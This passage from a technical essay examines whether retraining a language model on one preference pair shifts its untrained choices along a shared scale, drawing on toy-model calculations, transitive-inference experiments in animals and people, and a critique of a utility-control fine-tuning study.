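where u(x) is one value per option, used in every comparison, and w(x,y) is a separate term for each pair, whose sign flips when the options swap places. Without the w terms, this is a pure shared scale. Without the u terms, it is a table of separate answers. With both, the model can store a new answer in either place.

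Suppose training has to raise the score of the parrot (B) over the kayak (A) by T. Gradient descent on a model of this form ends at the change with the smallest sum of squared parameter changes, out of the infinitely many that would work. The score depends on only three parameters, all with equal strength, so each changes by the same amount: u(B) rises by T/3, u(A) falls by T/3 and w(B,A) rises by T/3. Against a mug that was not in the training data, the parrot's score then rises by T/3 and the kayak's falls by T/3. These shifts differ by 2T/3, so the propagation ratio is 2/3.

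If these scores are z-gaps and T is 1.414, as in the four-option example, the probability of choosing the parrot over the mug rises from 0.36 to 0.55. With a pure shared scale and an equal split, it would rise to 0.64. The trained pair's probability reaches 0.76 in both cases.

The 2/3 ratio depends on which parameters training can update, not on the starting values of u and w. A model whose choices came entirely from shared values, with every w at zero, would give the same ratio as one with large pair-specific terms. A ratio below 1 therefore doesn't prove that separate rules produced the old choices, because training may have added an exception to a model that had none.

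The toy model can also cover training with the options in only one order if we add a term b for a general leaning towards the letter "A". If the parrot is always Option A, training also changes b, and each of the four parameters contributes T/4. Every prompt that contains neither trained option, such as the one about the mug and the goldfish, then shifts by T/4 towards "A". If the researcher trains on both orders equally, the two updates to b cancel, and the earlier result holds.

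Now let the researcher train the parrot against several partners, each time with a target shift of T. By symmetry, all the partners' values fall by the same amount, and so do all the pair terms rise by one common amount. Call both amounts t. The parrot's value has to supply the rest, T − 2t. With m partners, the sum of squared changes is

(T − 2t)² + 2m·t²,

which is smallest at t = T/(m + 2). The parrot's value therefore rises by mT/(m + 2), and so does its score against any option that never appeared in training. That is a third of T for one partner, half for two and four fifths for eight.

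Raising u(B) helps with all m trained comparisons at once, whereas each pair term helps with only one, so as m grows, more of the change goes into the shared value. The propagation ratio also rises with m: it is (m + 1)/(m + 2), or 0.9 for eight partners. Training on every pair within a group of options has a similar effect. If the target shifts fit one scale, the ratio for a third option outside the group is N/(N + 1) for a group of N, or 0.91 for ten options and 45 trained pairs.

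### Additive and conjunctive representations

Psychologists and neuroscientists study a closely related problem called transitive inference. A person or animal learns that A ranks above B and B above C, then has to choose between A and C without having seen that pair. In *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024) worked out when simple learning systems can do this. If a system represents a pair additively, as the sum of one part for each item, its choices are automatically transitive. If its representation is partly conjunctive, with some features specific to the combination, it can still generalise, provided that learning favours small weights. A single number, the conjunctivity factor, determines how it behaves.

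Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, extend the theory to orders with exceptions. They consider models that learn only a weighted sum of fixed features, so the similarity of two pairs in those features is exactly their gradient overlap. It takes one value when the pairs are identical (κs), another when they share one item in the same position (κo) and a third in all other cases (κd). The conjunctivity factor is

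α = 1 − 2(κo − κd)/(κs − κd).

α is 0 for a purely additive representation and 1 for a purely conjunctive one, which amounts to a lookup table. The toy model has overlaps of 3, 1 and 0, so its α is 1/3. More generally, when training covers one pair in both orders, the propagation ratio in such a model is 1 − α. Cheng and Lippl give a typical α of roughly 0 to 0.3 for networks with one hidden layer, and about 0.15 for a common variety, which would make the ratio about 0.85. There is no reason to expect the same figure in a large language model.

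Like the toy model, their solution is a difference between two ranks plus a term for the pair. They prove that the pair term affects only pairs in the training set, so the prediction for every untrained pair is exactly the difference between two ranks, whatever the value of α. If this result applies to fine-tuning, the changes on untrained pairs would all fit one scale even if the model had stored much of the trained change in pair-specific terms. A researcher who checked only whether the untrained pairs agree with one another would find perfect agreement and miss those terms. Detecting them requires comparing the trained pair with the untrained ones, as the propagation ratio does.

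Cheng and Lippl also fine-tuned language models, Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion parameters) and Qwen3.5 (2 and 4 billion), to predict which of two sports teams, or which of two poker hands, was likely to win. In the basic task, the models trained on the neighbouring pairs in a nine-item ranking, then answered questions about the other pairs. They generally got these untrained pairs right more often than chance, whether all weights or only the final layer had been trained. The gains were smaller with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a less resource-intensive method that learns a compact correction to the weights, and Llama 3.2 1B did particularly badly with it.

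This is good evidence that fine-tuning can build a scale from a few comparisons, but it isn't quite evidence that fine-tuning can change an existing one. The team rankings were arbitrary, so the models had little to overwrite. In the closest case, poker, the models had some prior knowledge and the researchers also trained them on the reversed ranking. Most set-ups generalised worse from the reversed ranking, although Llama 3.2 1B did better. The theory doesn't account for prior knowledge, because it treats all items as interchangeable.

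The task with an exception is relevant to retraining one choice while keeping its neighbours fixed. Cheng and Lippl kept the neighbouring pairs of the nine-item ranking and added one contradiction, that item 6 beats item 4, so that items 4, 5 and 6 form a cycle. A purely additive model can't learn the cycle and gives those three items equal ranks. A model with some conjunctive features can memorise it, but usually ranks the three items in reverse order, which also distorts the ranks of the items on either side. The theory predicts that the model will wrongly rank item 7 above item 3 if the representation is conjunctive enough or the penalty on large weights is strong enough.

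The language models mostly behaved as predicted. They generally ranked items on the same side of the cycle correctly, but their accuracy on pairs that spanned it was uneven and sometimes fell below 50%. When only the final layer was trained, a strong enough penalty produced the predicted error on items 3 and 7. So if a researcher trains a model to rank the parrot above the kayak, and adds examples to keep the kayak above the mug and the mug above the parrot, the added examples may shift options further along the ranking. The predictions were less reliable for LoRA, where the size of the correction didn't act like the penalty in the theory.

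All of this assumes that the model's features stay fixed during training. *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference* (2024) notes that networks which learn new representations during training deviate from the simpler models. Fine-tuning usually changes weights very little, so fixed features are a reasonable first approximation, but a long run with a high learning rate could change the features enough that the approximation no longer holds.

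### Why sparse training reveals more

The toy calculation for several partners extends to any conjunctivity factor. The table gives the propagation ratio when a model is trained on pairs that match one option with each of m partners, all with the same target shift, and the third option never appears in training. These ratios are illustrative calculations for models with fixed features, not measurements.

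| Conjunctivity factor α | 1 partner | 2 partners | 8 partners | 32 partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (purely additive) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 1/3 (the toy model) | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 1 (purely conjunctive) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one partner, a model at α = 0.8 behaves very differently from a purely additive one. With 32 partners, it produces four fifths of the shift that a shared scale implies, and measurement error could easily hide the remaining fifth. Dense retraining can therefore appear to change a shared scale even in a model that mostly uses pair-specific features. The untrained choices would have changed consistently, but this would be due as much to the training set as to the model. A high ratio after sparse training is stronger evidence of a shared scale, because the model could easily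 have stored the whole change in one pair-specific term.

A ratio near zero after dense training would still be strong evidence against a shared scale, because a purely conjunctive model gives a ratio of 0 no matter how many partners it is trained against.

Sparse training can also give evidence of whether the model uses the shared values to choose or only stores them. Suppose the network multiplies the difference between two values by a gain g before it reaches the answer, so that s(x,y) = g·[u(x) − u(y)] + w(x,y). If g stays fixed, the ratio for one trained pair is 2g²/(2g² + 1). This is 0 at g = 0, where the values exist inside the network but don't affect the choice, and rises to 0.67 at g = 1 and 0.95 at g = 3. Linear probes would find the values in all three cases.

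Sparse training gives a weaker signal. In the toy model, an untrained comparison involving the parrot moves by a third of T after training against one partner, and by four fifths of T after training against eight. A researcher can make up for this by training many pairs, as long as no option appears in more than one of them. In the toy model, the gradients of such pairs don't overlap, so fifty pairs trained together would each give a ratio of 2/3, the same as one pair trained alone. In a language model, the gradients would overlap at least through the shared wording of the prompts, but training each pair on a separate copy of the model would avoid that.

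## Experiments that retrain one pair in people and small networks

Psychologists have long run a similar test on people and animals, using arbitrary pictures or objects instead of preferences. They teach a subject an order one pair at a time, then train one more pair and check which other choices change.

### Transitive inference

In a typical test of transitive inference, a monkey learns from rewards to pick A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, and then has to choose between B and D. The experimenter uses B and D because each was the right choice in one training pair and the wrong choice in another. A was always the right choice and E always the wrong one, so a monkey could answer any pair containing A or E correctly without knowing the order. Miconi and Kay, in *Neural mechanisms of relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly*, list humans, monkeys, rodents, birds and insects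 among the animals that pass such tests.

Researchers disagree about what success at transitive inference shows. *Associative models fail to characterize transitive inference performance in rhesus monkeys* (Lazareva, Gazes and colleagues, 2020) describes the two main explanations. On the cognitive account, the animal represents the whole order and consults it. On the associative account, each item gains strength when the animal is rewarded for choosing it and loses strength when it isn't, and the animal picks the stronger item. If training starts with A over B and works down the list, the strengths can match the order by coincidence.

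Experimenters can distinguish between the two accounts by changing the rewards. Extra training on D over E gives D many more rewards, so the associative account predicts that pigeons will now choose D over B. Some do, but others keep choosing B. Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017), in *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, gave monkeys and people a block of trials on F over G alone before teaching them the list from A to G. The monkeys still learned the whole list. The people favoured F over unfamiliar items, but only briefly. Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2019), in *Reward associations do not explain transitive inference performance in monkeys*, set the size of the rewards so that maximising reward always conflicted with following the order. They concluded that reward associations can't explain the monkeys' choices.

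Lazareva and colleagues also fitted an associative model to the training records of 12 rhesus monkeys that had learned seven-item lists. The model predicted chance performance on new pairs containing the first item, and worse than chance on pairs containing neither end of the list. The monkeys did well above chance on both. Associative models have worked better for pigeons, so species may differ, but the evidence favours the view that monkeys learn an ordering of the items.

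This dispute only partly matches the one about language models. An associative strength is one number per item, used in every comparison, so an animal that chose by strengths alone would already have a shared scale. But it would have no way to revise the strengths of items that weren't in front of it during training.

### Joining two lists with one pair

List linking tests for that ability. Treichler and Van Tilburg (1996), in *Concurrent Conditional Discrimination Tests of Transitive Inference by Macaque Monkeys*, taught six macaques a five-item list, A to E, by training them on its four neighbouring pairs. They taught a second list, F to J, in the same way, then trained the monkeys on one pair that joined the lists, E and F. According to the review *Discovering Implied Serial Order Through Model-Free and Model-Based Learning*, the monkeys then chose as if they had learned one ten-item list.

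According to the review, monkeys that haven't been trained on the linking pair seem to compare items from different lists by their position in each list. They should therefore favour G, which is second in its list, over D, which is fourth. Training on E and F should reverse that preference, even though the trained pair includes neither D nor G. In the terms used for language models, D and G are a disjoint pair.

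A shared scale alone doesn't produce this reversal. Suppose the items in each of two lists, ABC and DEF, have the values 3, 2 and 1, and training has to put C one point ahead of D. The table shows two ways to do this.

| Item | Before linking | Only C and D change | Both whole lists change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| C | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| D | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
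| F | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

Both changes meet the target, and with equal noise both give a propagation ratio of 1. But if only C and D change, B and E remain tied, C overtakes B, and D falls behind E. The lists haven't merged, and each now contains a new error. A learner that fails to link lists may therefore still have a shared scale. A learner that succeeds also has a connection between the items of a list that lets them move together. In the earlier table of predictions, moving them together corresponds to changing the weight of an attribute, with list membership as the attribute.

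The example also shows why experimenters should retest the old pairs. When Lazareva and colleagues applied their associative model to monkeys that had linked two seven-item lists, it accurately predicted choices between the lists but failed on pairs within the second list, where the monkeys still chose in the right order. The model probably failed because the top item of that list had repeatedly gone unrewarded in the linking pair, which would lower its strength relative to its neighbours, as D falls behind E in the table.

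Monkeys don't always link lists. Treichler and Van Tilburg (1999), in *Training requirements and retention characteristics of serial list organization by macaque monkeys*, found that even experienced monkeys organised the items into one order only if they knew all the relations between them. List length also seems to matter. Treichler, Raghanti and Van Tilburg (2007), in *Serial list linking by macaque monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, trained four monkeys on three 15-item lists and then on the two pairs that joined them. The lists didn't immediately merge into one 45-item order, although three five-item lists had merged in earlier work.

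### Twenty trials on one pair

The most detailed human evidence comes from an experiment on what its designers call knowledge assembly. Yang and Maass (2026) later set out to model it in *The inherent capacity of neurons to learn order relations*. Thirty-four adults learned to rank 12 unfamiliar objects by "brispiness", a made-up quality. The objects formed two lists of six, shown in separate blocks, and participants received feedback only on neighbouring pairs. Then, in a brain scanner, they saw the objects one at a time and said whether each was more or less brispy than the one before, this time without feedback.

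They answered correctly on 86.0% of trials with the neighbouring pairs they had trained on and 96.7% of trials with untrained pairs from the same list. They ranked objects from different lists by each object's position in its own list, as monkeys do. For instance, they usually ranked the third object in one list above the fourth in the other.

Participants then spent about two minutes on 20 trials with a single pair, learning that the bottom object of the first list was more brispy than the top object of the second. When they repeated the full test, on average they ranked the first list above the second, including in pairs containing neither retrained object. But median accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 88.3% on the first test, and individuals varied widely.

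The researchers split the participants at the median accuracy. The more accurate half had mostly inferred the new order of all 12 objects. The less accurate half answered much as they had on the first test, even though they had learned the new pair, giving the trained answer 86% of the time, up from 5.8%. These participants seem to have stored the pair as an exception. A median split exaggerates how sharply a group is divided, and across all participants the tendency to stick to the old pattern varied by degree. Still, everyone had the same training, so we can infer little about how far the change has spread from how well a subject learned the retrained pair.

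Brain activity changed along with the choices. Before the 20 trials, activity patterns for the 12 objects in parts of the parietal and frontal cortex formed two overlapping lines, one for each list. Afterward, they fitted a single long line better. Participants whose patterns lengthened more also reordered their choices more, with correlations of 0.49 in the parietal region and 0.40 in the frontal one. These correlations can't show that the new arrangement produced the new choices, and participants may also have worked out the full order consciously.

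### What plain gradient descent lacked

The same researchers trained a small neural network on the task, with 20 hidden units and a separate set of input weights for each object. It learned by ordinary gradient descent, one pair at a time. After 960 steps it got 97.7% of untrained, non-neighbouring pairs right, so gradient descent was enough for transitive inference, as Lippl, Kay and colleagues' theory would predict. But even after prolonged training on the linking pair, the network learned that pair as an exception and left the two lists overlapping, so gradient descent was not enough for list linking.

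The failure occurred because a step on two objects changed only those two objects' input weights, not the other ten's. This is close to the middle column of the table, where only C and D change. The failure therefore doesn't show that the network relied on a separate rule for each pair.

To fix it, the researchers added a table of certainties, with one entry for every pair of objects. An entry rises when the network's error on that pair becomes small. Some certainty also passes between pairs, so if A is reliably placed relative to B and to C, the entry for B and C rises too. When training then moves one object, the rule applies the same update to every other object, scaled by the table's entry for the two objects. Moving the bottom object of the first list therefore moves the rest of that list with it, and moving the top object of the second list moves the rest of that list in the opposite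 direction.

With this addition, 20 steps on the linking pair were enough to reorder all 12 objects, but only if the certainties changed at the right rate. At a rate near zero, the rule reduces to ordinary gradient descent. At about 0.1, the lists joined. At much higher rates, the two retrained objects separated from their lists before the lists had finished moving. The researchers matched the more accurate participants with a rate of 0.11, and the less accurate ones with either 0.002 or 0.87. The match is good, but they chose the rates to fit the data, so it is weak evidence that the brain keeps anything like a table of certainties.

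### Networks that recall the neighbours

Miconi and Kay trained recurrent networks to learn new orders, rather than designing a learning rule by hand. The networks' connections change during the task by a Hebbian rule, meaning that each connection changes according to the activity of the two units it joins. A signal that the network generates controls the size and direction of each change. Gradient descent acted only between episodes. Over 30,000 episodes, each with a new set of random items and none with list linking, it tuned the network's fixed settings so that the network could learn an unfamiliar order within 30 trials.

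To test for it, Miconi and Kay gave a tuned network ten trials on neighbours from ABCD, ten on neighbours from EFGH and four on D and E, followed by a single test pair. They repeated this 2,000 times with new items. The network joined the lists and usually ordered pairs such as B and G correctly. A control condition replaced the linking pair with a single showing of E and F. Accuracy on pairs such as C and E then fell far below chance, because C is low in its list and E is at the top of its own. After linking, accuracy was consistently poor on C and D, next to the join. Monkeys show the same weakness, which one would expect if D had risen somewhat more than the rest of its list.

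Miconi and Kay (2023), in *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly*, traced how the change spread. When D and E appear, the network also activates coded versions of C and F, the items it has previously seen paired with them. After the feedback, the Hebbian rule adjusts every item that was active when the network chose, so C and D move one way and E and F the other. In runs where the network had never seen C paired with D, C didn't move. The monkeys in Treichler and Van Tilburg's 1999 study likewise needed to know the relations within the lists.

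Not every network learned this solution. In one set of 30 training runs, two networks performed slightly worse, and Miconi and Kay found that such networks adjust only the items shown in the current trial. They could still do transitive inference but failed at list linking. The comparison is useful because both kinds of network had the same architecture and training, and a test of transitive inference alone would have shown only a modest difference in accuracy.

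Yang and Maass obtain the same reordering with a much simpler model. A single artificial neuron computes an item's rank as the sum of two parts, one for the item and one for the list it belongs to. Training on the linking pair updates the weights for both parts, but the learning rate is eight times higher for the list's weights. After two presentations of the pair, the model ranked every item correctly in all 100 simulated sessions.

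The faster rate for lists helps preserve the order within each list. Suppose two lists each have six items, valued 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and training has to put the bottom item of the first list one point above the top item of the second. The gap between them has to shift by 6 points. If items and lists learn equally fast, the two items and the two lists each contribute 1.5 points. The bottom item then gains 1.5 points relative to the rest of its list and overtakes the item above it. If the lists learn eight times faster than the items, the bottom item gains only a third of a point relative to the rest of its list, and the order within the list stays the same.

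In each successful model, retraining some items changed others through a link that already existed between them. Yang and Maass created that link by giving the model a label for the list each item came from. A language model may not need such labels, because the network already represents descriptions of a kayak and a canoe with shared features, so a gradient step on one can change the other. However, these shared features depend on similarity in meaning, and two options that a model values equally may have little meaning in common.

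### Arbitrary orders and existing preferences

These experiments teach an order among items that had none. Participants learn about brispiness only from the feedback, and the linking pair gives them information they lacked. They favoured the wrong object before the 20 trials, but only because they had guessed from its position. A language model already has preferences among meaningful options before fine-tuning, and training it to choose the parrot over the kayak contradicts one of them. Cheng and Lippl's experiment with a reversed ranking of poker hands is closer to this situation.

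The linking pair also gives every test pair a correct answer. If every object in the first list ranks at or above its bottom object, and that object ranks above everything in the second list, the order of all 12 follows by logic. Retraining a model on the kayak and the parrot, however, doesn't determine how much of the change comes from each option. The choice between the parrot and the mug therefore has no correct answer on its own, so researchers need the propagation ratio instead of accuracy scores.

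## Rewriting a language model's fitted utilities to match a citizen assembly

Mazeika and colleagues retrained preferences that a language model already had. Their method, which they call utility control, trains a model so that its fitted utilities match a chosen target. They wanted it because the fitted utilities of existing models cluster on one side of American politics and place different values on lives in different countries. As the target, they chose the views of a simulated citizen assembly. In a real assembly, organisers pick ordinary people by lottery, and those people discuss a contested question and try to reach a position that most of them can accept.

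### Votes from simulated citizens

The team drew profiles from the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey, each with an age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and home state. It then labeled each profile Democrat or Republican with equal probability. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a large open-weight model from Meta, answered each forced-choice question six times, each time as a person with a different profile. The share of answers that chose an option became the training target. If five of the six chose the parrot over the kayak, for example, the target was 0.83.

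This is a minimal version of an assembly, in which a separate group of six citizens voted on each question without discussion. The prompt also told Democrats not to assume far-left views and Republicans not to assume moderate ones, which probably moved the target to the right. These choices weaken the case that the target represents Americans, but they matter less for testing whether untrained preferences change consistently, which only requires a target that differs from the model's existing preferences.

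The small number of votes matters more. Suppose that 60% of all possible citizens would prefer the parrot. Six random votes would give the parrot a majority only 54% of the time, with a tie 28% of the time and a majority for the kayak 18% of the time. If 80% would prefer the parrot, the figures are 90%, 8% and 2%. A model can therefore match the majority on nine questions in ten, as the retrained model did, only if most of the votes were lopsided. Many probably were, since the example outcomes in *Utility Engineering* include an asteroid that devastates the Earth and a gift of $10, and few citizens would hesitate to choose the gift.

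The assembly's votes also may not fit one scale, because pooling people with different rankings can produce preference cycles. The account of the experiment gives no accuracy for utilities fitted to the assembly's votes, so it's unclear how closely even a perfect copy of the assembly would follow a single ordering.

### Two losses and a frozen layer

The first loss is the supervised loss described earlier, with the assembly's vote share as the target probability. If 83% of the assembly votes for "A", the loss is smallest when the model answers "A" 83% of the time, so it trains the model to match both the direction and the strength of the assembly's preference.

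Mazeika and colleagues describe utility control as a way to reshape a model's underlying preferences, unlike methods that adjust surface behaviour. But their loss contains no utilities. It scores two answer letters on one question at a time, just as it would if the goal were to make the model memorise a list of answers. In the February 2025 version of the paper, they remark in passing that ordinary supervised fine-tuning doesn't define a model's personal preferences. By that standard, only the results can show whether this round of supervised fine-tuning changed more than the model's answers.

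A second loss protects the model's general abilities. It uses Magpie-Pro-300k, a large set of ordinary instructions and replies, and measures how far training has moved the network's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. For a text x, the loss is

Σ ‖h_l(x) − h⁰_l(x)‖², summed over all layers l,

where h_l(x) is the hidden state at layer l in the model under training and h⁰_l(x) is the same state in the original model. The team minimised the sum of the two losses.

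It also froze the output layer, which turns the last hidden state into a logit for every token. The team reports that the second loss preserved the model's performance with this layer frozen, but doesn't explain why freezing helps. A likely reason is that the second loss doesn't cover the output layer. If training could alter that layer, the model's ordinary replies could change without any change in the hidden states, and the second loss wouldn't penalize this.

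This design may confine the new preferences to forced-choice questions. The second loss penalises changes on ordinary conversations but not on forced-choice questions, so training can easily satisfy both losses by changing the hidden states a lot when a prompt looks like a forced choice and very little otherwise. The new preferences could then be consistent across pairs but disappear when someone asks about them in another format.

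### What changed after training

The team collected 12,746 questions about 373 outcomes and used 10,196 of them to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model than the one that played the citizens. They made two passes through these questions, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and kept the other 2,550 for testing. The model's answers matched those of the assembly's majority on 73.2% of the test questions before training and 90.6% after.

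Disagreements fell from about 683 questions to about 240. The sampling error on a test of this size is roughly 0.6 percentage points, so chance can't explain the change, but the result comes from one model and one target.

The model already agreed with the assembly on nearly three quarters of the test questions and disagreed on about 683. It switched to the assembly's answer on at least 65% of those 683, and on more if it lost any of its earlier agreements. That is a large change, but up to 35% of the original disagreements may have remained, which is more than the overall agreement of 90.6% after training suggests.

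Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, and counted how often it named the option with the highest fitted utility. The rate fell by almost a fifth, from 36.6% to 30.0%. They describe this as "mostly preserved" and suggest that the model still uses its utilities, but how far either rate is above chance depends on how many options each question allowed.

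This kind of rate also can't show whether the open-ended answers changed along with the forced choices. Suppose training changed the forced choices, and therefore the fitted utilities, but left the open-ended answers unchanged, as the second loss encourages. The answers would then match the new utilities less often, and the rate would fall. The rate could also stay roughly level because the utilities of these particular options had barely changed. To distinguish these cases, the team would have to report how many open-ended answers changed and in which direction.

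The third result is that the retrained Llama model moved away from the cluster of most language models on a map of political preferences. The team made this map for an earlier part of the paper. It fitted utilities for 150 US policy proposals, both for language models and for more than 30 politicians and party averages, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The main axis separates left from right and accounts for 74.0% of the variation.

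The team calls the political bias "visibly reduced" but doesn't quantify the reduction. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct supplied both the assembly's votes and the politicians' positions, so the map isn't an independent check that the new preferences are balanced. The map is better evidence that the policy preferences moved together, since scattered changes to single answers probably wouldn't shift a summary of 150 utilities very far.

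To place the retrained model on the map, the team had to fit utilities to its new choices. Neither the main text on utility control nor the appendix reports how well those utilities predict choices left out of the fit. This accuracy would have been the experiment's most useful figure for judging whether the model's preferences share a scale, because it would show whether the new choices still followed one ordering. Agreement with the assembly shows only that the choices moved towards a target.

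### Untrained questions about trained outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues see evidence of "significant generalization" in these results. In their introduction, they make the stronger claim that the method "generalizes robustly to scenarios beyond the training distribution". The test accuracy doesn't support the stronger claim, because the test questions came from the same pool as the training questions. The political map might support it, but only if the 150 policies were absent from the 373 training outcomes, and they don't report whether they were.

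The more modest claim depends on how new the test questions were. The 12,746 questions cover at most 18% of the 69,378 possible pairs of 373 outcomes. But each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, and a random split would almost never leave an outcome out of the training set. Most or all of the test questions therefore compared two outcomes that had both appeared in training, in other pairings, so few if any were disjoint pairs.

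Such dense training makes success easy to explain, even in a model that relies mainly on pair-specific features.

The test may have been even easier, because the same pair of outcomes could have appeared in both the training and test data. The appendix mentions only "an 80-20 train-test split", which could mean splitting by pair or only by question. The dataset's size suggests that each pair produced two questions. By default, the paper samples 2N log₂(N) pairs for N outcomes, which gives the main experiment's 8,965 pairs for 500 outcomes. For 373 outcomes, the formula gives 6,373 pairs, and the utility-control dataset has exactly twice that many questions.

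The obvious explanation is that the dataset contains each pair twice, once with each outcome first, which is also how the team asks its questions elsewhere. This isn't certain, because a dataset with twice as many different pairs would round to the same total. But if each pair does appear twice, the questions cover only about 9% of the possible pairs, and how the team split them into training and test sets matters a great deal. Splitting the questions at random would put the reversed version of four out of five test questions in the training set, while splitting by pair would keep both versions in the same set.

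Both kinds of split leave 10,196 questions for training and 2,550 for testing, so the published counts don't show which one was used. The team has released the paper's code, which is worth checking before relying on the 90.6% figure.

Suppose that the split allowed twins and that the model answered 95% of the twinned questions as the assembly did, but learned nothing that helped with the rest and stayed at 73.2% on those. Its overall score would be 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 73.2%, or 90.6%. The headline result could therefore occur even if the effect of training did not spread to new pairs.

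In Cheng and Lippl's experiments, language models usually ordered untrained pairs better than chance after far sparser training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct therefore probably changed its choices on some pairs it had never seen in either order, but we don't know how many.

Other researchers have used cleaner splits for related purposes. Zhou and Ackerman tested their fitted utilities on a held-out 5% of the unordered pairs, which keeps both orders of a pair together in either the training or the test set. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) used a harder test that held out whole options. It trained a linear probe to predict fitted utilities on 4,000 tasks and tested it on 1,000 others. A similar split for utility control would show what happens to the utilities of outcomes that never appeared in training.

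### An edited scale, a new scale or an imitation

If the team did split by pairs, the training must have changed something that many pairs share, because memorizing separate answers would have left the model at 73.2% on the test questions. The training could have changed the model's old scale, or it could have added a new scale or an impression of how Americans vote.

The term "utility control" suggests that the model already had a scale with one value per outcome, and that training adjusted those values. This is less certain for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than it would be for GPT-4o. Coherence rises with model size, and Llama is much smaller than the models behind the paper's most striking figures, so it may have started with only a rough scale to edit.

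The model could instead have learned a new scale for these questions and kept its old values for other uses. Networks can learn a scale from scratch. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, only on comparisons between neighbouring items in a hidden ranking. The networks then ordered distant pairs they had never seen, and their internal representations of the items formed a line that matched the ranking almost perfectly. The assembly's votes on 10,196 questions contain much richer information about an ordering than neighbouring pairs do. But Singh's networks had no earlier preferences to compete with the new ranking, and the line they formed was sensitive to how the training ran.

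Imitation is harder to rule out. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on a great deal of text about American opinion, and fine-tuning may have led it to answer "Which would you prefer?" as if it meant "Which would most Americans prefer?" Those answers could fit a single scale very well, and the model may have been able to predict them before fine-tuning.

*Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (Ji, 2026) shows that such a substitution can look convincing. Ji built 12 small classifiers that answer three questions about a pair of workshops: which the group should choose, which keeps a promise and which helps more people. At first, the classifiers always recommended the promised workshop. Ji then replaced the weights that identify the first question with a copy of those that identify the third.

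On new conflicts between a promise and a larger group, the classifiers went from never recommending the larger group to always recommending it, in both orders. They still answered both factual questions perfectly. But they were only giving their answer to the third question whenever they received the first, which by these measures looks like a complete change of priorities.

Ji exposed the substitution by rescoring the same answers against a subtler goal: break the promise only if the other workshop helped at least three more people. The edited classifiers kept none of the promises they should have kept. The assembly test has no such second score, so a model that had adopted the assembly's preferences would do as well on it as one that had learned to predict the assembly's votes.

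Testing the model on outcomes left out of training would help distinguish these readings. A model that predicts American opinion should match the assembly on those outcomes too. If training had changed only the values of individual outcomes, the model's choices among untrained outcomes would stay the same. A change in the weight of an attribute would be harder to distinguish from predicting American opinion, because it would also affect those choices.

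Some evidence suggests that models absorb general tastes from training on unrelated material. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) had three open-weight models choose from lists of brands at different stages of their training. In 26 product categories, the brand that language models usually recommend differs from the one they usually name first. For running shoes, they usually recommend Brooks but name Nike first. DPO raised the probability of choosing the recommended brand over the first-named brand by 11, 16 and 24 percentage points in the three models.

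The training data contained almost no such comparisons. In 260,000 preference pairs for one family of models, Parikh found only three preferred answers and one rejected answer that recommended the picked brand. Choices other than brands also changed. One model chose pesto as a sauce 27% of the time before DPO and 67% afterwards.

Parikh suspects that the models picked up the preferences of the language models that had judged which answers were better. Only one model's data had a single judge, GPT-4o. In that model, DPO moved choices 8 points towards the brands GPT-4o itself prefers (90% interval 2 to 14). This evidence is modest, especially since Parikh had to query a later release of GPT-4o than the one that judged the answers.

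As with utility control, a model's choices can drift towards whoever supplied the training signal, even among options that weren't in the training. But Mazeika and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which mostly didn't change which brand Parikh's models chose. Parikh's study also doesn't test consistency, because the training didn't target a particular pair of options, so there is no trained shift to compare with the rest.

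Examining the retrained model's activations could help to distinguish an edited scale from a new one. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes a direction in the activations of two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, that predicts their fitted utilities for tasks and changes their choices when the activations are pushed along it. A researcher could find such a direction before utility control and check afterwards whether pushing along it still changes the model's choices. If it does, and the outcomes have moved along the direction, the training probably edited the old scale.

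Repeating the questions in other settings would also help. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's deployment context changes how it ranks countries. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed stable when the questions followed long software engineering logs, but their account of utility control includes no such check on the retrained model.

### Studies that come close to flipping a pair

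Utility control retrained thousands of answers at once. A more direct test would reverse a language model's preferences on a few chosen pairs, then remeasure its preferences on the untrained pairs. About ten searches of preprints up to autumn 2026 found no such study. The searches didn't cover blogs or forums, where an informal version could easily have appeared.

*CounterMoral* (2026) is the closest work on single judgments. It edits a language model's verdict on one action at a time, then checks whether the model still gives the new verdict when the action is reworded. For judgments based on an ethics of care, ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.68 out of 1 on the edited verdicts and 0.22 when the action was reworded. LoRA scored 1.0 and 0.64. ROME, which rewrites a small part of one layer to change a single association, scored 1.0 and 0.31.

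These scores are a reason for caution about flipping a pair. If a model values options on a shared scale, a change in an option's value should carry over to another description of the same option. A large drop after rewording suggests that the edit was partly tied to the wording. Rewording is a weaker test than a linked pair, though, and the paper tested verdicts on single actions, not choices between two. Its results therefore can't show whether an edit would also change how the model ranks that action against others.

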